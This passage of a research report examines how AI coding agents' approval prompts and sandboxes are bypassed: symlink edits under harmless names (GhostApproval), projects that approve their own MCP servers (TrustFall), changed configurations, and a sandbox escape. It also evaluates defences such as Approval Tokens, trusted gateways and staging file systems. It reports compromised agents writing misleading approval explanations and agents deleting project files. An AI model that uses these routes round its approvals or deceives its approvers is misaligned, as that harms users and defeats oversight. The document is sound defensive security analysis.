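The theory doesn't always support more protection either. If vendors paid for every loss, users would have less reason to read a prompt. Prompts also take up users' time, which the vendor doesn't pay for. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the computer scientist Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm it prevents. OpenAI's objection that repeated prompts cause approval fatigue fits this argument. The company gave that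 reason itself, but this doesn't prove that the reason determined its decision.

Anderson also argued that releasing a product early and securing it later can be rational where an early lead tends to last. The evidence that this happened with coding agents is circumstantial. Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code and built Antigravity on it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes flaws that its author had reported to Windsurf in May 2025 and found still present in Google's product. Google may have been in a hurry, or the earlier reports may never have reached it. The author guesses that the launch caught Google's security team somewhat off guard.

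### What the bounty rules reward

The rules of Anthropic's bounty programme, dated 7 May 2026, are fairly favourable to researchers who find ways around Claude Code's permission prompt. But Anthropic warns that it may close new reports of this kind as duplicates while it works on a broader repair, and it pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Both rules make sense for a vendor that wants to fix underlying causes instead of individual flaws, but they give researchers less reason to look for further examples, which might show that the broader repair is incomplete.

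Under the policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix. The policy excludes social engineering (attacks that trick a person) but doesn't specify whether a misleading project folder counts. Anthropic probably didn't apply these exact rules to the reports that Wiz and Mindgard sent in February, because it took reports through a separate disclosure programme until 7 May. Under the new policy, earlier disclosures remain subject to the rules in force at the time.

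OpenAI widened its rules shortly after rejecting Mindgard's report. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty programme for safety problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers Codex and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Mindgard's finding would meet that threshold, because Codex loads changed configuration every time. But it involves no injected text, so the report would have to qualify under a broader category that requires plausible and material harm.

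One Codex report shows what can happen when a flaw falls outside a vendor's bounty programme. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, reported a way out of the Codex sandbox on 24 February 2026. Its *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) records that OpenAI had reproduced the behaviour by 6 April but rejected the report a week later as outside its bounty programme. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it didn't accept bounties and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default version of Codex. The Zero Day Initiative published on 28 April, 63 days after its report, without having received a date for a fix.

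This was a sandbox flaw that didn't involve approval, and OpenAI's point about the default version is a separate reason to give it low priority. Still, when asked about a fix, OpenAI responded by talking about scope.

Google's rules for its AI products, introduced in October 2025, cover attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information "without user approval", in SecurityWeek's words. That phrase fits attacks that bypass the approval prompt better than attacks that get a user to click "yes" by mistake, although Google's full rules may be clearer.

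A flaw that earns no bounty may still get a fix. In November 2025, Google listed two kinds of attack on Antigravity as known issues, so new reports of them could not earn a reward. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google was already working on both issues. Google did pay a bounty for the report of another Antigravity flaw, which let an attacker run code even in the product's Secure Mode. According to CyberScoop, Google patched that flaw 53 days after the security company Pillar Security reported it.

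Microsoft announced in December 2025 that critical flaws directly affecting its online services would qualify for a bounty by default. That doesn't settle how it would treat a misleading prompt in a program on the user's own computer, such as VS Code.

### How long repairs take

Mindgard contrasts the three rejections it received with Cursor's repair of MCPoison, and is right that the repair took 13 days. Check Point Research reported the flaw privately on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Mindgard also says that the fix was "on the public changelog", but according to Check Point Research, the release notes didn't specifically mention the vulnerability. Users who read the notes would not have known why the update mattered. Cursor explained this the following week in an advisory, which The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes.

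Published timelines allow a wider comparison. The Claude Code dates below come from Donenfeld and Vanunu, and the GhostApproval dates come from Wiz.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: changed MCP server kept its approval | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Code: MCP servers started before consent | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 19 |
| Claude Code: hooks ran without a clear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 36 |
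| Antigravity: Secure Mode bypass | 6 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 53 |
| Claude Code: access key sent before consent | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 61 |
| Amazon Q: GhostApproval | 5 March 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 83 |
| Antigravity: GhostApproval | 26 February 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 85 |
| Cursor: GhostApproval | 27 February 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 98 |

Cursor had both the shortest repair time, 13 days, and the longest, 98 days, so the 13-day repair is weak evidence of how quickly the company usually works. The 98 days may be too high, because Wiz gives a single date for Cursor's fix and its CVE, and the fixed version could have come out earlier. Anthropic repaired one flaw in 19 days, so it can move quickly when it accepts that something is a vulnerability. This suggests that it refuses to fix others more because it considers them out of scope than because it lacks the capacity.

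Some repairs are also harder than others. Comparing a stored command with a new one is a small change, but a fix for symbolic links may have to cover every tool that writes files.

The table includes only flaws that vendors fixed, so it overstates how quickly vendors fix flaws in general. Cognition took 113 days to acknowledge Wiz's report about Windsurf. Augment acknowledged its reports within two weeks but had announced no fix when Wiz published its findings, 144 days after the report that Augment could write outside the project.

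### Three related repairs and a declined report

Adversa AI argues that Anthropic has been fixing one underlying problem piece by piece. In each case, a setting in the project's own files weakened a protection the user relied on. Anthropic fixed three such flaws between October 2025 and March 2026, by the dates of its advisories, and then declined a fourth report, TrustFall. Adversa AI says that each fix covered only the reported setting and that Anthropic never audited the practice of letting projects supply such settings.

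The advisories support part of this account:

- **CVE-2025-59536.** As GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) confirms, this flaw let project code run before the user accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic made MCP servers wait, but left projects able to approve their own.
- **CVE-2026-21852.** A project could redirect Claude Code's network requests to an attacker. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) records that Claude Code sent these requests before it showed the trust prompt, which could reveal the key that gives access to the user's Anthropic account.
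- **CVE-2026-33068.** A project could ask for bypass-permissions mode, and Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog altogether, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes.

Adversa AI's table is less accurate about the fixes. In it, Adversa AI writes that Anthropic blocked projects from using the settings in the second and third cases. But according to Donenfeld and Vanunu, who reported the second flaw, Anthropic made Claude Code hold back all network requests until the user accepted the dialog. For the third, Adversa AI describes a red warning in its own text, not a block.

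All three flaws let a project act before the user had agreed to trust it, and Anthropic fixed each one. TrustFall starts its MCP server after the user has agreed. Anthropic could therefore have been applying one rule consistently, which is how it explained its decision to Adversa AI.

Even so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have found every breach of that rule in a single review. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another flaw from November 2025, which Adversa AI leaves out. When Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a tool for managing JavaScript packages, it could run code from the project before the user accepted the dialog. This broke the same rule, although the flaw didn't use Claude Code's own settings.

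Adversa AI's table also omits a better precedent for TrustFall. In July 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that hooks in a project ran as soon as the user clicked "Yes, proceed" in the trust dialog. The dialog had said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another prompt. Anthropic published an advisory and made the warning clearer, even though the code ran after the user had agreed. The newer dialog no longer contains the warning about MCP servers. Anthropic had once treated poor disclosure in this dialog as a security problem, so it is harder to explain by timing alone why it rejected TrustFall.

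Separate repairs can have innocent causes. Different people found the flaws at different times. GitHub's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) credits a separate reporter for the third one, and two others reported the Yarn flaw. A security team also has good reason to release a narrow fix quickly, since blocking a whole group of settings could break the shared set-ups that teams depend on. Anthropic told Donenfeld and Vanunu that it was developing further protections, and it may have audited these settings privately and decided to keep them. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic neglected the wider problem.

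### Publicity, customers and rivals

Publication can push a vendor to fix a flaw, either beforehand to avoid bad publicity or afterward in response to it. AWS, Google and Cursor all fixed GhostApproval before Wiz published its findings. They may have wanted to finish by then, but they might have made the same fixes anyway.

Stronger evidence comes from older software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They studied flaws that vendors could patch, and publicity may have less effect on a vendor that says its product is working as intended. Researchers can at least get such a vendor to explain itself. After several reports, for example, Google began listing Antigravity's problems publicly.

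Vendors also differ in how they try to influence when researchers disclose flaws. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may, although it says it fully supports their right to publish. Google pays rewards only if researchers give it time to fix the flaw, but its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds, "we buy bugs, not silence". If a vendor has closed a report without planning a fix, a researcher who is asked to wait for written confirmation has no obvious date to expect it.

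Business customers have more bargaining power than individual users, and vendors build controls for them. Claude Code, for example, has administrator settings that can stop projects from approving their own MCP servers, which is circumstantial evidence that large customers care about the problem. These settings could also reduce the pressure for a general fix, because a company that has locked its own settings has less reason to complain about the defaults. No published account shows that a customer's complaint led to any of the repairs in the table.

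One vendor's fixes seem to have done little so far to prompt others to make similar changes. Cursor's fix for MCPoison had been public for about six months when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rejected Mindgard's reports. Claude Code and Copilot CLI had not copied Gemini CLI's more informative trust dialog when Adversa AI compared them. Most buyers probably can't see these differences. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail to reward quality that buyers can't judge before they pay, and Anderson applied his argument to secure software.

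### What the researchers stand to gain

Most of the companies that report these flaws also sell security products or services. Wiz ends its account of GhostApproval by describing how its own monitoring product detects the attack. Adversa AI and Mindgard sell security testing for AI systems, and Check Point sells a broad range of security software. A finding brings them more attention if it has a memorable name and seems to affect a whole industry.

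Wiz is also connected to Google, one of the six vendors it tested, which agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion. Wiz's post does not mention the deal. The post says that Google "engaged constructively", while it criticises Anthropic's position at length. Nothing suggests that Wiz adjusted its results, and it rated the flaw in Google's product as critical. But the deal is relevant when comparing Wiz's descriptions of the vendors.

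These interests affect the security companies' interpretations more than the basic facts they report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't dispute the behaviour that Mindgard demonstrated, and the three vendors that fixed GhostApproval evidently took Wiz's findings seriously. The companies' commentary needs more careful reading. Mindgard's mistake about Cursor's changelog and Adversa AI's claim that Anthropic had already blocked similar settings both make the vendors that rejected the reports look worse by comparison, though either could be an honest error.

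Commercial interests can also affect who gets a warning. Adversa AI reported TrustFall to Anthropic, then checked three other agents and decided against notifying each vendor because it considered the problem an industry convention. It published the findings with a harmless demonstration for all four products. That reasoning is debatable, since each vendor controls its own trust dialog and could have changed it before publication.

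Vendors have at least as much at stake. They decide which reports count as vulnerabilities in their own products, and when they reject one, they avoid having to fix the flaw, publish an advisory and possibly pay the person who reported it.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that connects to a device or network. This probably includes coding agents installed on a user's computer. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess their products' risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable use. They must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and fix later vulnerabilities without delay. They must also generally publish information about a vulnerability once a fix is available, so a silent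 fix like Cursor's would normally no longer be enough. Authorities can fine manufacturers that breach these duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act requires products to protect commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". If a colleague changes the command behind an approved MCP server, Anthropic could argue that the user authorised the change by trusting the folder. A regulator could answer that users can't authorise a change they were never told about. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for attacks outside a vendor's threat model. But it requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, so vendors can argue that a particular protection isn't needed.

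Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it. The reports could still help show whether criminals use post-approval failures, provided that vendors classify these failures as vulnerabilities.

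The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by defects in their products, including software, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a user's claim.

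### Could the user's approval limit a vendor's liability?

Under the Directive, a vendor cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability towards an injured person, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Approving the action could count as fault, depending on what the prompt showed.

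If a user approves deleting a folder without reading an accurate prompt, the vendor would have a strong argument that the user was at fault. That argument is much weaker for GhostApproval, in which the prompt named the wrong file. A court would also consider what safety the public is entitled to expect. Under the Directive's introductory text, warnings cannot by themselves make a defective product safe, so a general reminder to review every command would be unlikely to protect the vendor.

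The limits on who can claim, and for what, matter more for coding agents. Only individuals can claim, and the Directive covers injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes. It covers data like Nick Davidov's deleted family photos, although someone who recovers them at no cost may have no loss to claim for. It excludes a database used for work, as Grigorev's probably was, regardless of the prompt's wording. A company also can't claim for stolen source code.

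The Directive is therefore likely to put more pressure on vendors of agents for home use than on those whose customers are mostly programmers. Businesses will still depend on their contracts and on other national laws. There is no evidence so far that either law has influenced a fix. Every fix in the table came before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began, and no court could have applied the new liability rules to an agent yet.

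## Which protections work, and what do they leave open?

Some protections against post-approval failures are small changes to the approval prompt, while others limit what a command can do after the user approves it. Each addresses a particular failure, so a product that adopts only one could still be exposed to the rest. Researchers have tested the more elaborate designs as prototypes, but the simplest repairs are supported mostly by reasoning and by their use in existing products.

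### Simple repairs

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Where it already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Show the real file path | An edit under a harmless name changes a sensitive file | Claude Code from version 2.1.173, as a warning for sensitive files |
| Write nothing before approval | The file changes before the user can answer | Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity |
| Ask again when configuration changes | A new program runs under an old approval | Cursor, for MCP servers |
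| Ignore a project's own approvals | A project approves its own MCP servers | Claude Code, if an administrator turns this on |

Wiz recommends that a harness follow any symbolic link before it displays the prompt, and add a clear warning if the real file is outside the project. In GhostApproval, the user would then have seen the name of the login file. This repair takes little work, but it helps only users who recognise the real file as sensitive, and the link could still change after they answer.

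Kodathala and colleagues included such a switch in a set of simulated attacks. The switch always succeeded when the approval didn't name a specific action, and never when the system tied the approval to the exact action. A harness should therefore write to the location it displayed, rather than look up the link again and accept whatever it finds.

The failures in Windsurf and Amazon Q would not have happened if the agents had written nothing before the user approved. But an agent that needs ten edits may then have to stop and wait ten times. A file system that holds changes back until the user has reviewed them can avoid most of these stops.

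A harness can also block a project from approving its own programs, and accept such approvals only from the user's settings or their company's. In TrustFall, a file that came with the project made Claude Code skip the prompt for the project's MCP servers. The rule would need to cover more than MCP servers since, according to Mindgard, a project's configuration can also influence Codex's sandbox and approval rules and its choice of model provider.

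Mindgard did not test such a rule, but it would probably be easy to enforce because the harness can identify which file each setting came from. Each team member would have to approve the team's shared servers once, and anyone who approved a server without knowing what it runs would be no safer than before.

### Fingerprinting configuration files

Take again the developer who trusted a colleague's project in January, before someone changed the program behind one of its MCP servers in March. Mindgard proposes a check that would catch the change:

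1. In January, when the developer trusts the folder, the harness computes a fingerprint of each configuration file and of any script those files refer to. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same one.
2. The harness stores the fingerprints with the trust decision.
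3. At the start of every later session, it computes them again. In March, one of them no longer matches. The harness pauses and shows the developer the old text, the new text and the name of the person who made the change. It does the same if someone has added or deleted a file.
4. If the developer approves, the new fingerprint replaces the old one. If they refuse, the harness doesn't start the changed program.

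This would address the failure Mindgard found in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, regardless of who made the change or how small it was. Mindgard doesn't report building it, and says a finished version would have to handle some awkward cases.

A matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed. If the project was already hostile when the developer approved it, the fingerprint will still match and the approval will stand. A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so the developer still has to judge it. The name attached to the change may not help, because in one attack Mindgard describes, the attacker uses a colleague's stolen access token.

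The program can also change while the files stay the same. A configuration file might make the computer download the newest version of a package each time, or connect to a server run by someone else. The fingerprint would cover the configuration file but not the downloaded package or the program on the server. A harness could partly fix this by requiring a fixed package version, but it can't take a fingerprint of a program on another company's computer.

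Mindgard's check runs when a session starts, but in the attack on Kiro, the agent changed its own configuration and Kiro loaded the new version during the session. A harness that reloads configuration would have to repeat the check before each reload, then load the same copy it had checked.

### The Approval Token

Fingerprints can show that a file has changed, but they don't show who is using a permission. Wang designed the Approval Token for that purpose. It is a record that ties a permission to seven fields:

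$$\text{token}=H_k(\text{principal},\ \text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ \text{SHA-256(arguments)},\ \text{scope},\ \text{expiry})$$

A grant in Wang's formal account consists of a principal (the person who gave the permission), an agent, a session, a tool and a scope. The token adds a fingerprint of the arguments and an expiry time. $H_k$ is a fingerprint that only someone with the secret key $k$ can compute. A separate program creates and keeps the token, so the agent never receives a copy it could reuse or alter.

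Suppose the main agent has permission to run a script, and a subagent tries to run it. A program that Wang calls the guard intercepts the call before it runs. The guard looks for a permission whose scope covers the command, and blocks the call if there is none. Here it finds one, so it recomputes the token using the caller's identity and session. It then looks for a matching stored token that has not expired or been revoked. The subagent's identity produces a different token from the main agent's, so the guard finds no match and blocks the call.

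When a user approves a pattern, there are no exact arguments yet, so the prototype's arguments field stores a fingerprint of the pattern's text. The scope field already contains that text, so only the guard's comparison of the command with the permission limits the arguments.

Wang tested the token by replaying the recorded calls from 118 earlier runs through the guard:

| Test | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
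|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal (simulated) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Tool: different tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The replay did not include the test in which a different program ran under the name `cat`. Wang expects the token to miss that failure because the name and the tool stay the same.

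The improvements in the delegation and temporal tests are statistically significant ($p < 0.00001$ for each), but this adds little because the guard follows a fixed rule and can only refuse calls. The replay confirms that the prototype works as Wang designed it. The temporal result is weaker than the delegation result because the earlier session was again made up.

The one argument run that changed was the one in which the agent had added `git status` after the approved commit. The guard required an exact match, so it refused the whole line. It would have done the same in a project with no `git commit` hook, so the refusal is not a partial success against the hook.

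Wang also ran the guard live with Claude Code. It blocked the unwanted call in all three delegation runs and all three temporal runs, but none of the six runs finished its task. In the delegation runs, the guard blocked something that was part of the task. A separate token for the subagent might solve this, but Wang hasn't tested one.

A live argument run went worse. The guard blocked five git commands that only displayed information, some before the commit and some after, but allowed the approved commit, which again included the scratch notes.

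The prototype is also unfinished. All the permissions came from settings Wang wrote beforehand. The part meant to create a token after a live prompt doesn't yet check that the user said yes. The prototype also doesn't fully isolate the secret key from the agent, and Wang hasn't tested whether an agent could obtain it.

### Why checking a call misses its effects

The scope and argument results would stay the same even if the guard compared commands more carefully. Suppose one copy of a project has the commit hook and another doesn't, and the same agent, in the same session, issues the same approved commit in both. The guard reads identical fields in both cases, so it must allow both commits or refuse both, even though only one is harmless.

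The effects, $E(c,\sigma)$, differ because the computer's state, $\sigma$, differs, and the seven fields don't include $\sigma$. The guard also decides before the command runs, when the hook hasn't done anything yet.

Approval could catch this failure only if the harness examined the project's hooks and scripts and worked out what they would do before the user answered. Wang calls this initial effect validation and leaves it as an open problem. It would need either a program that can analyse arbitrary scripts or another model to judge them, and that model could be wrong too.

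### Prompts written by trusted software

The token also doesn't protect against a prompt that misleads the user. *Approve What, Exactly?*, the October 2026 paper by Kodathala and colleagues, describes a defence in which trusted software writes the prompt from the actual call, and only that call may run. They built it as a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every important action has to pass through.

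Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address:

1. The agent sends the email call to the gateway, and may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, computes its fingerprint and stores it. The agent gets back only a reference number.
3. The gateway sends an approval card to the user's phone. It writes the card from the stored call, so both recipients appear in the title. The agent's explanation appears separately, with a label saying that it may be false.
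4. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device.
5. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

The card also shows invisible characters and flags long stretches of blank space, which would help with the kind of hidden text that OpenClaw's prompts once missed.

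Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a security protocol. Tamarin proved that the gateway runs only what the user approved, and at most once per approval. The first result assumes that the user decides from the card instead of the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register a passkey in the user's name, and that the approval page shows the right card. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

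The researchers then simulated 609 attacks in which the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's request while asking for something else. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway wrote it. The remaining 3% all used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval. For these figures, the researchers assumed an approver who carefully compares the card with the task. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, the gateway's card made no difference until they removed the explanation, which cut the success rate from 54% to 5%.

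Showing the trusted confirmation on a separate phone instead of the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered to remember permissions. But none of the attacks took control of the computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help most.

Some products already run only the approved call. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether eight approval mechanisms from software for building agents do this. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, one passed partly, and four let someone change the action after approval. One of the four was Agno's, where the substitution Kumar had reported still worked in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

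The gateway still can't fully protect users when an attacker wears them down with repeated requests. It also can't fully control actions that its rules allow without approval.

### Language models as approvers

In some products, such as Claude Code's auto mode, a language model now answers approval requests in the user's place. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much such a model's decisions depend on the information it is given. They gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious ("near misses"). Each model judged every request from the agent's description, from the trusted card, and from the card without the agent's explanation, for a total of 6,120 decisions including repeats.

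The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. Every model did better with the card. The weakest rose from 13% to 90%, and no model caught more than 52% from the description alone. In the email example, all 15 models approved the action when they read the agent's version but refused it when they saw the card.

The gap is mostly due to missing information. The agent's description of the email never mentioned the hidden copy, so even a perfect approver would have had no reason to object. In one case, an attack and a harmless request had exactly the same description. The low score is therefore good evidence that an approver shouldn't rely on the agent's account, though it is poor evidence that the models judge badly. Anthropic's classifier already works without the agent's messages, but this test didn't include it.

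On the card, the models did worst against attacks that replaced a value with another plausible one, but they still caught 88% of them. Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions. Unlike the gullible simulated approver, these models used the reliable information when they had it.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the trusted card, but none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had filled the messages with placeholder text to avoid using real content, and this text appeared on the card but not in the description. Several models reasonably objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. They gave this reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%.

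The placeholders don't explain the high catch rate. Even if every refused attack in which a model mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92%.

Kodathala and colleagues state that no people took part in their study. Every approver was either a language model or a simulation with assumed error rates. People may gain much less from an accurate card than these approvers did. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw an action's exact arguments still approved many forbidden requests, although those tasks often depended on earlier steps. A model also doesn't get bored when it reviews many cards, which is an advantage if its judgement is good enough.

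### Sandboxes, staged changes and undo

Some protections limit what a command can do, so they don't depend on anyone predicting its effects. The most familiar is a sandbox. If an approved test program tries to read a private key outside the permitted folders, the operating system can block it, regardless of how the command was worded.

However, sandboxes are poorly suited to everyday work. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Codex and Cursor had one on by default, and both offered to rerun a blocked command without it. In 41 of the 290 reports they studied, the sandbox was too strict, too loose or both. It blocked tests and builds that needed outside files, while leaving the agent free to delete anything in the project. A sandbox would not have kept the scratch notes out of Wang's commit, because they were inside the project. A sandbox that covers only shell commands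 also does not restrict an MCP server that the harness starts directly.

Zhong and colleagues built a different kind of protection, a Linux file system called YoloFS. It sits between the agent and the real files and does three things:

- **Staging.** When the agent edits a file, YoloFS makes a copy and the agent changes that copy. When it deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. At the end, the user sees a list of changes and decides whether to apply them. The agent can't apply them itself.
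- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong.
- **Permission by file.** If a program tries to open a file that the user has restricted, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.

Git offers some of this already, but it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete its history.

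To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for mistakes also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, without being told to look for it.

In the remaining three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. For example, a script that prepared a website for release also deleted the source code, and Claude Code treated this as normal. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. But no user took part, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a real change list could be far longer.

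The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission prompts, but Codex with its sandbox needed just as few. The software standing in for the user allowed every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. The table therefore shows how often each product interrupts people, but does not measure whether they would answer well.

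YoloFS would probably help less with the `git commit` hook than with a deleted file. The commit doesn't change the scratch notes, but stores a copy of them in Git's internal files, under names that mean nothing to most people. YoloFS would list those files and could undo the commit, but someone would first have to realise that the notes were in it. Zhong and colleagues didn't test a case like this.

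YoloFS is a better match for GhostApproval. It would hold an edit made through a symbolic link in the staging area, so the login file would keep its old contents until the user had seen the list. This works only if the edit passes through YoloFS. Zhong and colleagues connected YoloFS to the commands the agent runs, so edits by an MCP server that starts with the harness might bypass it.

### What the protections cost

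Several of these protections add prompts. A fingerprint check adds one whenever the configuration changes, which may be rare. In simulations of ordinary tasks, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues prompted the user for approval 0.75 times per task on average, and up to 1.6 times in some kinds of work. That many prompts is bearable for a payment or an email, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session.

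More prompts can also make users less careful with each answer, an effect called approval fatigue. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to say yes with each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The order changed when they assumed a different rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish how often to ask, but it illustrates that asking about everything may not be the safest policy.

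Refused work is harder to measure. If a developer's agent makes 100 decisions a day, the developer loses two actions when a model approver wrongly refuses 2% of them, and sixteen when it wrongly refuses 16%. Most real requests are probably easier to judge than the near misses in the study, so the true rate could be lower. But a user whose agent keeps stopping needlessly may turn the protection off, as some people in the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues did. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

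Staging replaces many small decisions with a larger one at the end. The user is interrupted less often, but has to read the whole list of changes before any of them reach the real files. If an agent worked overnight, its changes would not take effect until the user read the list in the morning.

A file system can undo changes to its own files, such as a deleted photo, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or make a stolen password secret again. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before a program reads a restricted file, but that protection again depends on a person reading the prompt.

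It also couldn't have saved Alexey Grigorev's database, because that was in the cloud, not on his laptop. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could offer similar staging and undo, but they built these only for files.
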